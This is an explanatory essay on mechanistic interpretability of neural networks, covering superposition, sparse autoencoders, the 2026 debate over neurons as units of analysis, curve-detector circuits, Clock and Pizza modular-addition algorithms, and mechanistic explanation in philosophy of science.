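A more flexible option is a direction in activation space. A layer's activations form a vector, and a direction is a set of proportions in which to combine them. If two units have activations of 3 and 4, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single neuron is the special case in which one proportion is 1 and the rest are 0. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with directions in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Explanations based on principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons.

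A layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a principle for choosing among them. A layer can't have more perpendicular directions than units, but a network may represent more features than it has units.

### Three features in two dimensions

A network that stores more features than it has dimensions is using superposition. Suppose it has only two numbers in which to store three features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). It can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

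*v*₁ = (1, 0), *v*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *v*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the vector is (1, 0) and the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the recovery is perfect. If the first two features are present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the final values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network recovers the right features at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the network recovers none of them.

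This trade-off is worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. If each of the three is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 0.7 per cent of inputs. A network that stored only two of the features, each in its own number, would miss the third in the 5 per cent of inputs where it is present.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on tasks of this kind. When features were common, a network with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important features. When features were rare, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room to store extra features this way, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.016, compared with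 0.5 in the three-feature example.

In the example, neither of the two stored numbers stands for a feature. The first goes up with feature 1 and down with either of the others. If language models store features this way, their neurons will look polysemantic, and the features that share a neuron may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together. Many researchers took this to explain units like the one for cats and cars, and stopped treating neurons as the parts to study.

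But a neuron can look polysemantic for other reasons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. The observer may lack the concept that the neuron represents. A comment on the post gives the example of entropy, which can rise when two different gases mix and in other situations. Someone who had never heard of entropy might conclude that a gauge measuring it was responding to unrelated things.

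### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector *x*, turns it into a longer list *f* of numbers that are zero or positive, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

*f* = max(0, *Ax* + *a*), *x̂* = *Df* + *d*.

Each column of the matrix *D* is a direction that may correspond to a feature, and each number in *f* is the strength of one such feature. Training adjusts *A*, *a*, *D* and *d* to minimise the average, over many activation vectors, of

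‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Researchers usually fix the length of the columns of *D*, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the second term by shrinking *f* and lengthening the columns to compensate.

Accurate reconstruction alone does not determine the features. In the three-feature example, the directions add to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all rebuild the same vector, (1, 0). Their penalties are *λ*, 4*λ* and 7*λ*, so the second term is smallest for the first list, which is the correct one. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues, also in the Transformer Circuits Thread, applied the method to a one-layer language model. They found thousands of features in a layer of 512 units, and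 people could interpret these features much more easily than the units.

The method assumes that the features are sparse, and the experimenter has to choose both *λ* and the number of columns. With more columns, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find one complete list of basic features. They first moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar feature already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder's list was incomplete. They then trained a new autoencoder on the directions another autoencoder had found. A feature for Einstein split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so the longer list was not made up of basic features. Making the autoencoder larger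 therefore can't solve both problems alone.

### Population geometry

The disagreement among autoencoders may be less serious for groups of features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can find different individual features but reproduce the same subspaces. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a few directions. Two independent directions, for example, give a plane. The subspace could then be the stable part, even if it can be divided into individual features in several ways.

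Some information also depends on how points are arranged within a subspace. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and that moving a day's representation around the circle changes a model's answers to questions about dates. Moving two days ahead is a turn of two-sevenths of the circle, or about 103 degrees. A list of seven separate features would leave out the order of the days, which is needed to count from one day to another.

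Neuroscientists have a similar reason for studying populations of cells. Hu and colleagues describe a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding every cell that responded selectively to the task. Someone who looked only for selective cells would have missed this information. But decoding information from the brain does not establish that the brain uses it, just as finding a circle in a network does not establish that the network uses it unless changing the circle changes the output.

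### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped make the case against treating neurons as the parts of a network, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. He also thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both.

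Cammarata blames faults in InceptionV1's architecture for the confusing neurons in its later layers. When he trained a version with ordinary improvements but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, with one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If lack of space forced networks to combine unrelated features, the smallest networks should have had the most arbitrary neurons. This is his best evidence, although it depends on a judgement about which neurons are easy to interpret.

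Cammarata gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open language model. Neurons in such models pass one weighted sum through a smooth function and multiply the result by another weighted sum. Their activations can therefore be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He thinks many apparently unrelated jobs come from "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron's job broadens during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

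A technical paper followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of units, the "experts". The paper is not an independent check on Cammarata's essay, because he is one of the five people who wrote it and all five work at Goodfire, an interpretability research company, but its measurements are more systematic.

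Tigges and colleagues first removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations at each step, which tests whether many small effects add up. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent, so the combined effect was small on average but not negligible. On the 2020 scaling curve, a model with a third fewer weights has a loss higher by roughly the same amount.

The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and which later components use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

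AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each one. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

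Researchers outside Goodfire have found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already reported that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It added the word "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

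### Objections

The first reactions to Cammarata's essay, which MIT Technology Review collected and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised, came before the technical paper. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. The November measurements partly address Potts's criticism but not Hilton's point, because even an accurate label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together.

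In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire had also left untouched an expert block that processes every token. Once inneratom-ai counted this block, Goodfire's procedure kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

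These numbers weaken the claim that so few neurons matter, at least for models without experts. They don't refute the claim that individual neurons have interpretable functions, which inneratom-ai has not yet tested. Explaining a single capacity also doesn't require all 286,000 neurons, because the loss depends on everything that helps the model predict text.

Results may also depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would still hold for gibberish, for attempts to get round a model's safety training, and for patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works only on familiar text would do little to help predict how a model will behave in a new situation.

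Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, where she thinks the interference would be too harmful. Arithmetic supports her expectation about the stream. A model with 32 layers of 16,384 neurons has more than 500,000 neurons writing to the stream, each along its own fixed direction, but a stream of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be good parts for explaining what a layer computes, but we would still need directions to explain what passes between layers.

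### Choosing parts for a question

Much of this dispute assumes that a network has one correct set of parts, which Williams and colleagues call the "One True Decomposition". They question this assumption. Larger autoencoders split features, but this looks like a failure only if one expects a single list of features. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which are the real parts. Similarly, researchers who want to control a network's outputs may need to divide it differently from those who want to understand how it generalises.

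Which parts are sensible depends on what is being explained, because a mechanism is always a mechanism of some phenomenon. The neuron that adds "John" is a sensible part for explaining why a model names the author of the fourth Gospel, and the circle is for explaining how it counts days. The parts still have to contribute to the phenomenon, so not every division is acceptable. If two divisions lead to different predictions about the same ablation, at least one prediction is wrong. Whether weak activations matter for a given capacity is also a question of fact, whatever the researcher's purpose.

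Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis. They would have researchers first specify the phenomenon precisely enough to know what kind of organisation could explain it, and then look for evidence at neighbouring levels. Researchers often instead begin with a favourite kind of part, find something interesting, and conclude that the network is organised at that level. For example, someone who finds a neuron that is active whenever a sum needs a carry should check whether the other neurons contain the same information without it, and someone who finds the information spread across a whole layer should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce the behaviour. The best choice of part may also change as the research goes on. In some language models the algorithm stays much the same through training while the attention heads that implement it change,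 so an explanation that named only those heads would soon be out of date.

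## How parts are organised into a computation

After choosing the parts of a network, researchers still have to find out how they work together. Connecting the same parts differently can change what the network does, though different arrangements can also produce the same behaviour. Researchers have worked out the arrangement in detail for a few small circuits. Two of the best known are a circuit that detects curves in images and one that adds numbers on a circle, and later work has revised the account of both.

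### Aggregates and organised systems

In 1997 the philosopher William Wimsatt set out tests for whether a whole is just an aggregate of its parts. We can swap parts, add or remove some, or rearrange them, and see how a property of the whole changes. The mass of a heap of sand stays the same when we rearrange the grains, and it falls in proportion when we take some away. A clock's ability to keep time fails these tests, because the clock stops if we swap its escape wheel with another of its gears. The tests apply to one property at a time, so a clock's mass is an aggregate even though its timekeeping isn't.

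If a network's behaviour passed the tests, we could explain it by measuring what each part contributes on its own and adding up the results. This is roughly true of an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks. If the behaviour fails the tests, an explanation also has to include which parts feed which others, in what order and with what effect.

Two units are enough to fail. Suppose a small network should output 1 when exactly one of two lamps is on. Each input *x* is 1 if its lamp is on and 0 if it is off, and the network computes

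*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂.

With one lamp on, the output is 1 − 0 = 1, and with both on it is 2 − 2 = 0. The first unit counts the lamps that are on, and the second responds only when both are, so neither unit detects "exactly one" by itself. If we remove the second unit, the network just counts the lamps that are on. If we keep both units but exchange their outgoing weights, the output with one lamp on becomes −2.

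Moving a unit to a different place in its layer doesn't change what the network computes, as long as all its weights move with it. Changing how the network's parts are organised therefore means changing the connections between them, and the weights contain most of the information about that organisation.

A transformer is not just an aggregate of its parts, although its final vector is the sum of everything the layers add to the residual stream. Removing an early attention head subtracts that head's contribution and also changes what later layers add, because they take the contribution as input. Some later layers may even make up for the loss.

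### From edges to curves

The curve detectors are ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron for cats and cars. Each responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and more weakly as the curve turns away from it. Google trained the network only to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog, and the curve detectors developed during that training.

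The researchers first had to establish what these neurons detect. In *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), they noted that many of the photographs that most excited one neuron showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The neuron responded most strongly to images with clear curves at the right orientation. Over all images, though, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only about 55 per cent of its average output. Some of the remainder came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which the researchers found by tracing which parts of an image had excited the neuron.

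Photographs mix many properties together, so the researchers also drew curves and varied their radius and orientation. Some of these plain drawings raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average, which rules out the possibility that the neuron detects clocks rather than curves.

The drawings also raised the possibility that the neurons might respond to any shape with the right orientation, since they tolerated a wide range of radii and even responded a little to straight edges. To test this, the researchers drew angles and rounded them off in steps until they became curves. The strongest response grew with each step. This is good evidence that roundness matters, although angles are only one of the many shapes that could have the right orientation.

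*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then explained how the network computes these responses. The circuit has about 50,000 weights and begins with Gabor filters, small grids of weights that respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. The filters feed into units that respond to rough lines, and those units feed into detectors for clean lines and for early, less selective curves. The line and early curve detectors then feed into the ten curve detectors. At each stage, a unit has positive weights from detectors for simpler shapes that lie along the outline of the shape it detects.

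An arch detector needs a positive weight from a detector for rising lines on the left, from one for horizontal lines at the top, and from one for falling lines on the right. An arch excites all three at once. If we exchange the left and right weights, the unit still has the same parts, but it no longer detects arches because its total input is highest for three strokes that don't join up.

To check that they had understood the circuit, the researchers built their own version of it. One of them set all the weights by hand without looking at the original values, as Rohin Shah of DeepMind described in the *Alignment Newsletter*. The neurons in the hand-built circuit responded similarly to the original ones over a range of radii and orientations.

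On its own, the rebuilt circuit is only a how-possibly explanation: it shows one way a network could detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 is organised the same way comes from its weights, where the researchers had already found line detectors feeding into curve detectors. The rebuilt circuit was also less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture. The explanation therefore covers how the network detects the shape of a curve, but not everything that makes its detectors work on photographs.

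### Recurring patterns of connections

The researchers could set so many weights by hand because the circuit is repetitive. The ten curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, as are many of the line and edge detectors that feed them. Someone who understands one detector can therefore get the others by rotating the whole arrangement. According to Shah's summary, this reduces the number of weights to work out by a factor of about fifty, which would take 50,000 weights down to roughly 1,000.

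A motif is a recurring pattern of connections. One example is equivariance, in which a family of units computes the same thing in different versions, such as different rotations or mirror images. A circuit can build such a family, pass it on or merge it. A circle detector could merge a family of curve detectors by adding up their responses to curves at every orientation around a centre, and it would then respond the same way however the image was turned.

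A second motif limits how much one unit can inhibit another, and it may explain why curve detectors respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. A unit that inhibits another directly, through a negative weight, can lower the other's total input without limit. If it instead silences a third unit that was adding 3 to that total, the total can fall by at most 3. *Curve Detectors* suggests that the stronger response could be a by-product of limiting inhibition in this way. It also offers other explanations, such as that the network may have learned to expect these lines because clock faces and wheels have them, and doesn't settle which is right.

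Transformers also have motifs. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which help a language model continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later has "Ada" again. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of "Lovelace" contains the information that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer gives the position of "Lovelace" a high score and copies "Lovelace" forward as the likely next token. The copying head has to come second because it depends on the information that the first head adds.

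Explaining neural networks would take much less work if the same motifs were found in many of them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed, as one of three "speculative claims", that different networks develop similar features and circuits. The researchers found curve detectors in every vision model they explored in detail, but Shah considered this the least well supported of the three claims because the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

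### How later work changed the account of curves

The ten detectors covered the orientations unevenly, with two large gaps. The original researchers thought that "double curve" neurons, which responded to curves at two quite different angles, partly filled these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same early layers. Some of the features matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two features for single curves and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton strengthened the sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew, which suggests that the third was an artifact of the method. Gorton called the work a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic count.

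Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, think that both lists of detectors divide something continuous into separate pieces. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which directions switch on and off in groups called blocks. One block of 16 directions responded to curves at every orientation. As they rotated a drawn curve through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed loop in activation space.

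Fel and colleagues then split this loop into simpler motions. The components that went round once, twice and three times per full turn of the curve accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance respectively. The component that goes round twice has the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. They use it to explain why some families of curve neurons respond at both orientations.

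A method that looks for blocks might find them even if the network doesn't use them. Fel and colleagues therefore tested their method on artificial data made by adding known circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. So the method works when such shapes exist. But the evidence about curves in InceptionV1 comes mainly from recording activations while rotating a drawing, so it doesn't establish whether later layers use the loop.

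The loop and the ten neurons are at least partly compatible, because a family of rotated neurons already implies a loop. If the neurons are exact rotated copies, neuron *i* responds to a curve at angle *θ* with strength *g*(*θ* − *θᵢ*), where *θᵢ* is its best angle and *g* is the same bump-shaped function for all of them. As *θ* goes through a full turn, the ten activations together must trace a closed loop. Any such bump is a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn, which are the components that Fel and colleagues measured. Neither of the later studies challenges the finding that line detectors feed curve detectors. They replace the ten curve detectors at the end of the list of parts with a larger set or with one continuous quantity.

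### Adding on a clock face

Addition modulo 12 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. The network gave correct answers for pairs of numbers that were not in its training data, so it wasn't only looking up stored answers. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarises their account of how the network learned to do this as memorisation, then circuit formation, then cleanup.

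The finished network represented each number as a point on a circle. For addition modulo *p*, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number. On an ordinary dial *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, so each hour is 30 degrees. The coordinates of the point are cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and to add two numbers the network has to add their angles. It can do this by multiplying coordinates, because

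cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

The network then scores every possible answer *c*. It multiplies the two results by cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) respectively and adds the products, which gives cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

For 7 + 8 on a twelve-hour dial, the angles are 210 and 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is three o'clock. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbour 4 scores 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

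With more numbers on the dial, the right answer stands out less. Modulo 59, the number next to the right answer would score 0.99 if *k* were 1, so a small error could tip the choice. The network therefore uses several values of *k*, called frequencies, and adds up their scores:

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(*wₖ*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

With frequencies of 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 in total, while the next number scores about 0.69. A wrong answer may score well at one frequency but is unlikely to score well at all of them.

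### Averaging the points

In an ordinary transformer, attention can carry out the multiplication, because the proportions in which a head mixes information depend on the input. To see what happens without input-dependent attention, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at constant values. Both kinds could learn the task perfectly, and in the examples that the researchers studied most closely, both represented the numbers as points on circles. The researchers called Nanda's method the Clock. In the networks with constant attention, they found a second method, which they called the Pizza.

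The Pizza method averages the two points. On the twelve-hour dial, the midpoint between 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, halfway between 210 and 240. The midpoint between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies at 45 degrees, directly across the centre. Every pair with the sum 3 has its midpoint on the line through these two points, and each of the other eleven sums has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint.

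It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for ordinary units because |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). Let *X* be the sum of the two cosines and *Y* the sum of the two sines. One version of the method that Zhong and colleagues describe computes

*α* = (|*X*| − |*Y*|)/2 and *β* = (|*X* + *Y*| − |*X* − *Y*|)/(2√2).

For 7 and 8, *X* and *Y* are both −1.37, so *α* is 0 and *β* is 0.97. The point (0, 0.97) again lies in the direction of three o'clock. This works because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Taking the absolute values roughly doubles the angle of the midpoint, which turns half the sum into the whole sum. The trained networks used more complicated combinations of absolute values that work on the same principle.

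The method fails when the two points lie opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8. The right answers are 8 and 10, but the network has the same midpoint for both pairs and can't tell them apart. The formula for the score includes this weakness:

score(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for the pair 7 and 8 and 0 for the pair 1 and 7. The Clock, by contrast, gives the right answer a score of 1 for both pairs.

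No two numbers modulo 59 are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Zhong and colleagues therefore checked whether the score of the right answer depended on the difference between *a* and *b*. Their measure is near 0 if the difference accounts for nearly all the variation in this score and near 1 if it accounts for hardly any. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

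A second test compared how a score responded to small changes in the vector for *a* and in the vector for *b*. A network that uses only the average of the two vectors should respond the same way to both changes. In the Clock, the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*, because the method multiplies them. The two effects had a similarity of 99 per cent in the network with constant attention and 33 per cent in the other.

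The clearest test left each network with only one of its circles. In the network with constant attention, accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts. In the other network, accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in the scores of the network with constant attention, and the Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent.

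Removing circles also shows how they work together. The Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle, 91.4 per cent with three, and 100 per cent with all six. The scores from different circles add up, so the total score is close to an aggregate in Wimsatt's sense, but accuracy is not, because it depends on whether the circles fail on different pairs. In this network, each of the three main circles had a companion circle on which numbers that were opposite each other on the main circle were close together.

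Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between the two designs by mixing ordinary attention with constant attention. More ordinary attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Most of their networks used neither method in pure form. About 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones met their strict standard for circular representations. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but these figures suggest that whether it appears depends on the network design and on how exact a circle one requires.

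### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza are more similar than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, to add 7 and 8 modulo 12, we can add their remainders separately for division by 3 and division by 4. This gives remainders of 0 and 3, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 3.

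Because 59 is prime, a network can split the problem this way only approximately. A group of units with frequency 15 has a period of 59/15, or about 3.9, so a unit that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers about four above and below it. Such a group narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number. A group with another frequency picks out a different set, and only the right answer fits all the sets well. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both a Clock network and a Pizza network.

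This claim is about a fairly abstract description, and it allows the two networks to differ in the details. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that even the details are nearly the same. They start from the finding that the total entering a typical unit in the first layer after attention is close to

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *ψ*),

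where *φ* and *ψ* are fixed shifts that belong to the unit. If the two shifts are equal, the total can be rewritten as

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos *φ* − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin *φ*.

Every such unit with the same frequency then depends only on the sum of the cosines and the sum of the sines, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. A layer of such units has the information that the Pizza method uses, but lacks the products of coordinates that the Clock needs.

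The shifts turned out to be nearly equal in hundreds of trained networks, with both ordinary and constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined the two example networks Zhong and colleagues published. In each, they found that two quantities accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in the totals for the frequency group they plotted, and that the points formed a flat disc. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

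Networks that received the two number vectors side by side, instead of added or mixed by attention, had independent shifts, so they kept four quantities, a cosine and a sine for each number. Together these give a point on a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the two cosines and the two sines flattens the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat all these networks as variations on one design. The flattening loses information, because opposite pairs that are separate on the torus coincide at the centre of the disc.

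The later analysis is compatible with the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. Their tests covered the whole computation from the number vectors to the final scores, while the disc describes the totals that enter the units partway through. Two networks could therefore share the disc but differ in how attention produces it or how later weights use it. The disc is evidence against the original account of the middle of the Clock network, in which the network multiplies coordinates, because it now appears to add them there. Whether two networks carry out the same algorithm then depends on how abstractly we describe them and which differences we allow within one algorithm.

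### What the answers and the parts leave open

The networks with ordinary and constant attention give the same answer for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, so a complete table of questions and answers cannot distinguish them. A more detailed record of behaviour would also include the scores behind the answers, which differ between the networks because in one of them the scores rise and fall with the distance between the two numbers.

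A list of parts would not have separated the networks either, because both had number vectors arranged in circles, a layer that mixes them, units that replace negative totals with zero, and output weights. Even after the later analysis, the researchers agree on which parts exist but disagree about what passes from one part to the next. An engineer's written design also does not show which method a network uses, since networks with the same amount of attention could use different methods depending on their width. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, therefore distinguish the architecture that programmers specify from the organisation that emerges in training.

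The same task can also require a different arrangement when the inputs take a different form. *Clustering and Alignment* describes research by Quirke and Barez in which a transformer adds ordinary multi-digit numbers by working on the digits in parallel and using different methods at different positions. Circles that wrap round at 59 would not be enough for this problem, because the network also has to carry.

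In the addition networks, researchers could write down a formula for each possible arrangement and compare it with the scores. In most systems nobody has such a formula, so researchers have to work out how the parts depend on each other by disturbing them in different combinations. Hu and colleagues give the example of a 2016 study in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain stayed active throughout the delay. Each side might have been maintaining the plan separately, or each might have depended on the other.

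When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. Either side could therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other through the connection between them. Silencing only one side would not have shown where the recovery came from, and a list of the active neurons would have been the same under every hypothesis.

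Knowing the organisation can also help people anticipate errors. Someone who knows that a network averages points on a circle can work out which sums it is most likely to get wrong before testing any. Kästner and Crook describe a less exact case in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" to the fruit. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. But they knew much less about how CLIP combines such neurons. It could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, yet they found neither a neuron for the city nor a circuit that combined "California" and "city" to represent it.

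## Testing whether a part belongs to the mechanism

When an experimenter touches the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, the worm backs away. Its sensory neurons, motor neurons and body muscles help produce this movement, while its gut and egg-laying muscles don't. A complete list of the worm's parts would include all of these, so it wouldn't show which ones belong to the mechanism for backing away. Philosophers call this the problem of constitutive relevance. The same problem arises with language models, because a typical model runs every layer on every token, and much of what the layers compute may have nothing to do with the capacity a researcher wants to explain.

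### Changing a part and changing the whole

In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. To show that something belongs to a mechanism, it is enough to show that it lies within the system, that changing its activity can change what the whole does, and that changing what the whole does can change its activity. A sensory neuron in the worm passes if silencing it stops the worm from backing away and making the worm back away causes the neuron to fire. A part is irrelevant if neither kind of change has an effect. If only one does, the test leaves the question open.

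Craver took his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward. For Woodward, an experiment shows that *X* affects *Y* only if the experimenter changes *Y* by way of *X* and not by some other route. In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected that nobody can do this when *X* is a whole and *Y* is one of its parts, as the second half of Craver's test requires. For example, someone can raise the total of a shopping bill only by raising the price of some item, and the higher price is not an effect of the higher total. Similarly, the worm's backing away consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting, so anything that changes the whole movement already changes some of the parts. Craver's test seemed to need either an impossible experiment or a whole that causes changes in its own parts, an idea both sides reject.

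Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied that experimenters intervene on the input to the whole process. The process starts with a touch and ends with a backward movement, and three ordinary experiments can establish that the neuron's firing comes in between. If experimenters touch the worm while silencing the neuron, the worm stays where it is. If they stimulate the neuron without touching the worm, the worm backs away. If they touch the worm while recording from the neuron, the neuron fires as the worm backs away. On this view, a relevant part is a causal link between the input and the output.

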